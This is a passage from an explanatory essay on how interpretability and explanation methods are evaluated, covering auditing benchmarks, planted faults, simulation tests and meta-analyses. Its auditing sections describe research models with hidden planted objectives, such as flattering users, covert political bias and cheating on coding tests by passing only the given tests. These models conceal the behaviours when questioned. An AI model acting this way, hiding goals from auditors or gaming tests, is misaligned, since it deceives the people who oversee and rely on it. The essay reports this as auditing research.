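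The heatmaps could also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the planted tag, where 1 is a perfect match. For dog breeds, plain gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 on a model that ignored it. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model she had. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

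### AuditBench

With language models, the planted fault can be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. The teams combined several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so the result is weak evidence of how much any one technique contributed. Such a game is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

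*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language model and the single target with 56. Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The targets rarely admit to the behaviour when asked. Each behaviour was planted in four targets. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one target in each pair is more resistant to questioning than the other.

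The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, working as an agent that chooses its own next steps. It can always chat with the target, and in every test except the baseline it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), it must list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The team ran this 16 times for each combination of target and tool, or 896 times per tool.

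| Added to ordinary chat | What the investigator gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The target's continuations of raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The target's guesses at what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The target's continuations of answers that someone else began | 51.6% |
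| The same three tools, without generated prompts | As above, but the investigator has to write the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Records of test conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers after a change to internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied inputs and return all the results at once, without looking inside the target. The same techniques gave no improvement without this help.

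Tools that use the target's internal activity did worse than these. On document-trained targets that were easier to question, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the more resistant targets they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, were among the better tools and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

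The type of target mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best tool beat it by 2.1 points. The leading tool got much of its score from document-trained targets, where it reached 86.6% on the easier version. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when it continues raw text. Auditors cannot count on this when a fault arises naturally, because the training data may not contain such documents.

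### Why evidence did not always help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the investigator does no better with it. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it.

In other runs the tool distracted the investigator. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. This helped them identify a target that defers to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified the target with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Under honesty steering, the target often admitted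 to faults it did not have.

The investigator could also fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which point towards the behaviour, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. An ideal reasoner might have gained from those features, but their behavioural value in this case was zero.

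The gap closed in some cases. For a target sceptical of AI regulation, investigators with chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs and those with a sparse autoencoder in 8, because features about AI governance prompted them to ask about policy. But this target was one of twelve on which the team had developed its tools, so the result may overstate how well they work. Investigators with activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and those with either of two tools that only prompt the target succeeded in 15.

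The scoring rule is also flawed because it counts one correct guess in ten as full success and doesn't penalise the nine wrong ones. In a real audit, someone has to follow up each false lead, and a developer might retrain a sound model because of one. As with the fraud analysts' accuracy, the ranking of tools could change if the criterion penalised false alarms. A stronger investigator might also make better use of the tools than Haiku 4.5 did.

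### Information from inside the model and information from asking it

A tool may help an auditor by getting the model to reveal something she could have learned by asking. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they built 720 small models to remove it. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to between one and four of the ten fields in its input. The team trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and a third to give a confident explanation that names only irrelevant fields, and gave the rest no training in explanation.

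An agent running GPT-5.1 is given ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same inputs. It writes a hypothesis about the rule behind the answers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's answers to the new inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. This is a forward simulation in which the explanation covers only the ten examples.

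| Added to the ten examples | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

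When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they did not, only relevance patching and gradients, both feature attribution methods, consistently helped. The newer methods, including circuit tracing, which maps the chain of internal features that leads to an output, were no better than having no tool.

Zhong and colleagues explain the difference by looking at what the scores depend on. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in its relevance patching score, but about 2% of the variation in its logit lens score. Which field it was explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens score. For example, the logit lens showed that the model had read the colour field, but not whether colour affected the decision. The sparse autoencoder in the earlier loan example has the same limitation.

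The team also proves a limit on what a tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the new input already give. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, it can add nothing. Like the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, this limit applies to an ideal reasoner, whereas a real reasoner may gain from a tool that only repeats what the examples imply.

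One of Pando's baselines suggests that this happened. A simple program that found decision trees consistent with the ten examples, and combined their predictions by vote, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It did not use the models' internals, yet it almost equalled relevance patching when the explanations were misleading. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are trees. Even so, the language model clearly did not use all the information in the examples, and part of the uplift from relevance patching may have come from compensating for this.

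Here too, a tool's measured benefit depends on the outcome chosen. Without explanation training, relevance patching raised accuracy at predicting answers by 4.7 points, but it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predicting answers also requires knowing the exact thresholds in the rule, and ten examples are often too few to determine them. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses race needs only the fields, so the tool is more useful to her than the accuracy gain suggests.

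### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a way to score explanations of behaviour that nobody planted in the model. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had an investigator model pick out unexpected responses. The investigator then edited the prompts to see which changes made the behaviour disappear.

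In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code that called randomNum(10, 2), a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

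Each edit becomes a claim that a certain prompt edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The team labelled a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing. The labels come from measured outcomes, so assigning them doesn't require knowing how the model works inside.

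A second language model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also consult one tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. For 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

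| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's performance, and two made it considerably worse. The result was the same with a second target model and with different limits on how often the predictor could use the tools. The team also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to find better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

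The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 became less accurate on true claims (from 73% to 63%) and more accurate on false ones (from 74% to 81%), because the descriptions made it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, it had leaned towards the right answer.

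Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they rarely connect a cause to its effect. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the predictor's estimate from the conversation improved its score by 0.001, so almost everything useful in them was already visible in the conversation.

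The team acknowledges that the test has limits. Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions without a tool by making the edit and seeing what happens. The team treats the test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They also barred the predictor from changing the model's internal activity, since that would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the experiment, so there may have been less room for uplift than the gap between 0.81 and 1 suggests.

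Some researchers argue that tools for inspecting models are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for likely causes. In every case, the first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. However, there were only four cases, and whoever wrote the descriptions knew the published causes, which might have made them easier to guess.

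### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The most serious objection to planted faults is that training a model on a single peculiarity may leave traces that natural faults lack. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. In their natural cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt. They use this difference to explain why tools that gave "clear uplift" in auditing games failed in their test.

 

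The difference in results may come from the task rather than from whether the behaviour was planted. AuditBench asked investigators to discover a general disposition, while Karvonen and colleagues asked predictors what caused a single response. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because tools that use internal activity helped with only some of AuditBench's targets.

Better evidence comes from training the same behaviour into models in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and the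 method that made a quirk easiest to find differed between quirks, tools and base models. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the results much less, so chance probably doesn't explain the variation.

Two of their findings suggest that the usual planted faults are too easy. One training method mixed the quirk into a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. Activation oracles and steering had their lowest or second-lowest success with this method in almost every case. The team also trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but 16.3% of the time in the new ones, although the new models were meant to show it equally often.

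Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged their general abilities. They retrained the models with a gentler method and the same hidden rules. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may explain some of its poor performance in Pando. The link is only a correlation, and it did not hold everywhere. In a separate set of medical models with planted biases, those with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their ability to chat.

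These results weaken Zhong and colleagues' argument for Pando, that tools which struggle in a simple, favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The argument holds only if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, which may not be true in a damaged model. Failure on both natural behaviour and faults planted by many training methods is much stronger evidence against a tool than failure on a single set. The evidence against sparse autoencoders as an aid to auditors is fairly strong, since they helped little or not at all in AuditBench, Pando and the test on natural behaviour. None of these experiments can show what share of natural faults an audit would find.

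### Should tasks like these steer research?

Researchers who study models' internals disagree about how much results on practical tasks should guide their work. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did badly at one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did better, particularly on messages unlike those in the training data. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, some of its members called for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on proxy tasks, and try simple methods first.

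Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast this with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of how models work. One reason to value such understanding before it has any use is that the most important faults may be ones nobody can yet test for. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour, such as searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, can fail when a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A planted fault is a poor substitute if the real one would look quite different, and the survey lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

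Pando offers some support for this side. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a programming agent, spend about 25 hours and roughly $600 trying to improve the score. It tested 78 variants and gained one or two percentage points in accuracy over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error. It improved the prompts and the presentation of the data but found no new source of information about the models. Working directly on a task may refine existing methods without producing the new ones that a harder audit would need.

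The argument for judging tools by tasks is that researchers can easily mistake a readable output for understanding. Heatmaps highlighted the hospital tag even for models that did not use it, and the logit lens showed which fields a model had read when researchers wanted to know which ones it used. Both outputs looked informative until researchers compared them with a known answer. Someone who claims to understand a model should at least be able to predict what it will do when the input changes, and the test by Karvonen and colleagues measures this without requiring any immediate practical use. Failing the test is a good reason for an auditor not to rely on a tool today, but a weaker reason to stop developing it, because the relevant information may be missing from the model's activity or nobody may have learned to extract it yet.

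## Whether a result on one task holds for another

The more closely researchers match a criterion to one job, the better it predicts success at that job, but the less useful it is for predicting success with other users, data and decisions. In the second fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues fixed the users (three analysts), the data (one retailer's doubtful transactions), the decision and the payoffs. Each choice made the result a better guide to fraud review at that retailer, but a hospital can't infer from the retailer's losses whether SHAP would help its doctors.

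At the other extreme, a researcher can calculate a deletion score for almost any classifier without knowing who will use the explanation. But a score that applies to many tasks may be uninformative about all of them, and deletion scores did not predict how much people learned from heatmaps. A general criterion is useful only if the methods that do well on it also do well on most of the tasks it is supposed to cover.

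Whether any criterion can meet this condition depends on how much the ranking of methods changes between tasks. If the same method always ranked first, one careful experiment would be enough to identify it. But Colin and colleagues found that the most useful heatmap for exposing a biased classifier was the least useful for telling foxes apart, and the ranking of feature attributions can also change between tasks.

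### The same methods on three tasks

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on three tasks, using both people and a trained "agent" that stands in for them. They call the procedure SimEvals. The agent is a small neural network, and the researchers train a separate one for each explanation method:

1. They choose the question that users will have to answer, and generate cases for which they know the correct answer.
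2. For each case, they put together what a participant would see, such as the input, the model's prediction and the explanation, and convert it into numbers.
3. They train the agent on some of the cases, with the correct answers, and measure its accuracy on new ones.

If an agent with SHAP values does much better than one without any explanation, the SHAP values must contain information the task requires. Blackwell's garbling result doesn't rule this out, because the questions here are about the model. The agent cannot see the model, so an explanation can add information that the input and the prediction don't contain.

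The first task was forward simulation with census data, for which Chen and colleagues took the human results from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. In the second, participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and judged whether a longer one would cost more. Each item had its own pricing model, so neither people nor agents could succeed by memorising how one model behaved. In the third, participants looked at plots for a model that predicts incomes and judged whether its training data contained an error. The error replaced the ages of some people, all with high incomes, with the average age, 38. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values.

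| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Say whether a longer item would cost more | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Detect the missing-value error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
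| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

Anchors returns a few conditions on the input, such as an age range, that are meant to be enough for the prediction. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves serve as the explanation.

LIME beat SHAP by 28 percentage points on the furniture question, and SHAP beat LIME by 19 points on the missing-value error. Both differences were statistically significant. A developer who tested the methods on only one of these tasks would have recommended the worse method for the other task.

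A simplified version of the furniture task shows why LIME did better there. Suppose a model sets the price at 30 − (length − 12.5)², and the lengths in the data are spread evenly from 7.5 to 17.5. Items of length 11.5 and 13.5 both cost 29. SHAP compares this with the average price, about 21.7, and credits the length with +7.3 in both cases. But making the first item slightly longer would raise its price, while making the second slightly longer would lower it. LIME captures this difference because it fits a line to the model's outputs near each item, which gives slopes of about +2 and −2.

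SHAP's comparison with the average helps on the third task. A model trained on the damaged data should learn that an age of exactly 38 goes with a high income, so a plot of SHAP values against age should jump at 38. LIME may smooth over this narrow jump when it fits its line, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The human results come from small samples, with 20 people recruited online for each condition in the two new experiments. Each person answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions. The difference between SHAP and LIME on the missing-value task was only just significant (p = 0.041). The two tasks differed in data and display as well as in the question. One used invented furniture with two features and showed a few numbers, while the other used census records and showed plots of 1,000 explanations at a time. The reversal is therefore evidence that the combination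 of question, data and display matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

The agent's accuracy is also a poor estimate of people's. With LIME, the agent reached 92.9% on the furniture question after four training examples, while people reached 69.4% after 15 practice questions. People's accuracy varied widely, and Chen and colleagues think many participants, but not all, learned to use the LIME scores. The researchers advise looking only at large gaps between agents and giving less weight to an agent's success when the explanation is complicated. They also warn that an agent can succeed with an explanation that would mislead people, so faithfulness needs a separate check.

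LIME's lead in forward simulation is also partly due to its display, which included the prediction of LIME's own simple model and so nearly gave participants the answer. When the agent saw only LIME's weights, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%.

Even within the task of finding errors in training data, the ranking of explanation methods depends on the type of error and how many records it affects. SHAP and GAM tied on the missing-value error when it affected many records, but when it affected 5% of them, the agent's accuracy was 81% with SHAP and 59% with GAM. For a different error, in which two columns held the same information, the agent reached 99.7% with SHAP in the most severe case, about 72% with GAM and 55% with LIME. The number of explanations matters too, since the agent detected the missing-value error only 63% of the time when it saw one SHAP explanation at a time instead of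 1,000. Chen and colleagues did not test these variations on people.

### When one explanation is better for every decision

The ranking of LIME and SHAP reversed between tasks that concerned different facts. Even when every decision depends on the same fact, such as whether a patient is ill, there may be no explanation that is best for all of them.

Blackwell's work on comparing signals gives the exact condition. One signal is at least as informative as another in Blackwell's order if an ideal reasoner scores at least as well with it in every decision problem:

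R(V₁) ≥ R(V₂) for every set of actions and utilities

By the earlier garbling result, a signal is at least as good as a garbled version of itself for every decision. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if V₁ is at least as good as V₂ for every decision, then V₂ is a garbling of V₁. For example, a full list of SHAP values is at least as informative as the six largest, because anyone with the full list can shorten it. For most pairs of methods, neither is a garbling of the other.

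Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease. Explanation A highlights a sign that appears in half of the ill patients and none of the healthy ones. Explanation B highlights one that appears in half of the healthy patients and none of the ill ones. Out of 100 patients, A shows that 25 are certainly ill, and the other 75 each have a 33% chance of disease. B shows that 25 are certainly healthy, and the other 75 each have a 67% chance of disease.

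The scores work as in the earlier biopsy example, so the fixed score for leaving a patient untreated is also the threshold above which the doctor should treat.

| Threshold for treatment | Ideal score without explanation | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the treatment is mild and the threshold is 20%, the doctor should treat every patient unless she can rule out the disease. Explanation A never lets her rule it out, so only B helps. If the treatment is dangerous and the threshold is 80%, she needs to be nearly certain before she treats, and only A helps. A researcher who measured accuracy would in effect use a threshold of 50%, find that the two explanations tied, and perhaps conclude that they were interchangeable.

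For an ideal reasoner, who loses nothing by having more to read, an explanation that showed both signs would be at least as good for any decision about this disease as one that showed only one of them. But the fraud analysts became slower when they had explanations to read, so a longer explanation could still be worse for them even if it is better in Blackwell's order.

Nobody can test every possible decision, but this isn't necessary when the unknown fact has only two values. *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses a result by Hu and Wu to show that if one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every decision about that fact.

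When neither signal is better at every threshold, an evaluator can choose a class of tasks and compare the signals' worst-case values, meaning the smallest gain each brings at any threshold in the class. Over all thresholds, this value is zero for both A and B. But suppose the hospital knows that missing the disease is at least as bad as treating a healthy patient, so the threshold is at most 50%, and that nobody would treat a patient with less than a 10% chance of disease. Between 10% and 50%, A's worst-case value is still zero, because A never changes the decision at thresholds below 33%. B's is 0.025, at the 10% threshold, so the hospital can choose B without settling on an exact threshold.

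If the hospital knew that the threshold was 50%, it could expect a gain of 0.125 from B, five times the gain it can guarantee across the whole range of thresholds. The size of the guarantee depends on how the evaluator scales the scores for different decisions, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses a standard family of scores that run from 0 to 1.

### Averages over many experiments

Another way to look for general results is to combine many experiments. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They took 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* mistakenly refers to "370 studies", but one experiment can contribute several effect sizes if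 it has several conditions or outcomes.

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A preprint of the analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, breaks the results down by type of experiment.

| Experimental conditions | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone |
|---|---|---|
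| With an explanation | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| Choosing an answer or a number | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| People better than the AI | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | 0.74 | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to factors that did matter, such as the type of task and whether people or the AI were better at it.

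The task can matter a lot even when little else changes. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, Cabrera and colleagues used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

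The average for explanations is weaker evidence than it may seem because it mostly compares conditions in different experiments. A prediction-only arm in the same experiment shows what an explanation adds for the same task and AI. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison across experiments could hide a benefit. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, and about 98% of the variation in the second comparison reflected something other than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect whether the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment.

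Explanations can have an average effect near zero across tasks and still have large effects on particular tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts did real tasks with an AI's predictions, either alone or with heatmaps. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them.

Some of the variation may be due to whether people find out the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers, only ten of which had conditions with this kind of feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31, 148 effect sizes). When they had both, they tended to do better than that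 benchmark (g = 0.30, 24 effect sizes), although the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn when the AI is reliable. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain their results. If Berger and colleagues are right, a disappointing result from an experiment without feedback may not apply to a workplace that provides it. This may be true of both fraud experiments, which withheld the feedback that the analysts normally get.

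The newest evidence on averages is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), AI agents found and analysed experiments with generative AI, extracting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and systems that give explanations may also differ in other respects. They also found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants. If that difference is real, experiments with crowdworkers, including those by Chen and colleagues, may understate what professionals would gain.

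### The case for general criteria

The most obvious advantage of general criteria over task-specific ones is that they make methods easier to compare. If one team tests its method on fraud analysts and another tests a rival method on radiologists, a reader cannot tell which method is better. If both teams report the same metric on the same model, she can at least compare the scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose shared benchmark tasks, payment schemes and measures for experiments with people. Shared tasks would make results comparable while still measuring people's performance, but a benchmark can come to differ from the jobs it represents, just as planted faults may differ from natural ones.

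Developers also release methods before they know who will use them. People have applied SHAP to credit decisions, card fraud and sleep recordings, and its inventors could not have run an experiment for each. It is reasonable to test a general tool first for properties that many uses require, such as giving the same explanation when nothing relevant has changed.

The third advantage is that agents take less time and money than human participants. In the second fraud experiment, professional analysts reviewed 3,500 transactions in time taken from their normal work. Chen and colleagues paid each online participant $2.50, or about $200 for all 80 people in one experiment. Training an agent on tables of data doesn't require a specialised processor. A developer could use agents to screen twenty candidate methods, which would be too many to ask three fraud analysts to test.

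These are good reasons to use general criteria early, but a final claim about a task still needs evidence from that task or a score checked against the task.

### Criteria for kinds of use

One compromise is to choose criteria for a kind of use, which is broader than a single job. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, list properties that an explanation might need and argue that their importance depends on what the user is trying to do. Besides faithfulness, the list includes:

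- completeness, or whether the explanation covers everything the AI uses
- stability, or whether similar cases get similar explanations
- compactness, or whether it leaves out unnecessary information
- communication of uncertainty, or whether it reflects how confident the AI is
- actionability, or whether it helps the user decide what to do next
- novelty, or whether it contains something the user did not know.

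No explanation can be fully complete, compact, stable and faithful. A complete explanation is rarely compact. Stability can conflict with faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of an erratic model will be erratic too. Liao and colleagues suggest that an engineer debugging a model may insist on faithfulness, while a lay person using an AI for advice may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. Stability may matter more to someone who wants to learn about the world from a model, because an erratic explanation is a poor guide to real patterns.

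This approach can also improve simplified tests. People who use AI advice need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, but forward simulation doesn't measure whether they can tell. Liao and colleagues propose asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. The same test could be used for fraud review, radiology and lending, and it is closer than forward simulation to what all three require.

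Liao and colleagues surveyed specialists in explainable AI and crowdworkers to find out which properties of an explanation matter for which uses. The crowdworkers imagined themselves using an AI system, and the two groups differed in how they saw some of the criteria. Surveys record what people believe they need, but in several of the experiments described earlier, people's preferences did not match their performance. The rankings of criteria for each use are therefore hypotheses, and experiments need to test whether explanations that score higher on each favoured property improve results.

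### From cheap tests to costly ones

Another compromise is to use several criteria in sequence. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, add SimEvals to the three levels of evaluation proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which gives four stages:

1. Score the candidate methods with formulas such as faithfulness measures.
2. Train agents on the data and question from the real task, and drop methods whose agents do no better than an agent without an explanation.
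3. Test the remaining methods on people with a simplified task.
4. Test the best of them on real users doing the real job.

Chen and Talwalkar report that results from agents trained on the fraud data agreed with those from the analysts, for whom LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter brought no improvement. If the researchers had trained the agents first, they might have used the analysts' time on more promising methods.

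Their other example, matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers, reached the third stage. With help from an expert in peer review, the team designed a simplified task in which people matched summaries to articles. Highlights from standard explanation methods made people's decisions significantly worse, although most participants who saw them thought the highlighted text was helpful. A method built for this task, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents, led to better decisions than either the standard explanations or the model's score alone. It doesn't explain the model at all, and it would be no use to a fraud analyst. It also hasn't been shown to help real conference organisers, because the simplified task may leave out some of what makes their job difficult.

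When explanation methods are tested in stages, a method that fails an early test never reaches the users it might have helped. Formulas are the riskiest way to screen methods. The evidence about deletion scores suggests that they could easily discard the method that would have helped most, so it is safer to use them only to remove methods with obvious defects. Screening with agents is better, but it measures only the information in an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* points out that a statement of the AI's overall accuracy can help people make better use of what they know, even though it is the same for every case. An agent would gain nothing from such a statement, but in Lai and Tan's experiment the statement helped people more than heatmaps did. A developer who screens with agents should not rule out simple aids of this kind until people have tried them.

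## Why explanation methods are hard to tune against a task criterion

Testing in stages helps a developer choose among existing methods, but she may also want to improve a method by repeatedly changing its settings and measuring the result. LIME, for example, has settings for how many altered copies of the input it samples and how many features it shows. A computer can run this loop against a faithfulness score in minutes, but running it against the results of a real task requires people to do the task, usually far more than a developer can recruit.

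### Two tuning loops

Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025), in *o-MEGA*, automated the first kind of loop for a model that matches social media posts to claims that fact-checkers have already examined. The explanations highlight the words that made the model match a post to a claim. The program repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of 11 attribution methods and a value for each of its settings.
2. Generate explanations for a set of matched posts and claims.
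3. Score the explanations for faithfulness, with measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and for plausibility, by how well they overlap with words that human annotators marked.
4. Use the scores so far to pick the next method and settings.

One search tried 14 combinations in 23 minutes and found the same method, with the same score, as an exhaustive search of all 35, which took 67 minutes. The annotators had marked the words beforehand, and the search needed no further human input.

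The speed does not show whether the result is useful. Across all 11 methods the team compared, faithfulness ranged only from 0.927 to 0.967, while plausibility ranged from 0.354 to 0.675. Plausibility therefore largely determined the winner, a method that hides parts of the text and records how the match changes. Nobody tested whether its highlights helped fact-checkers.
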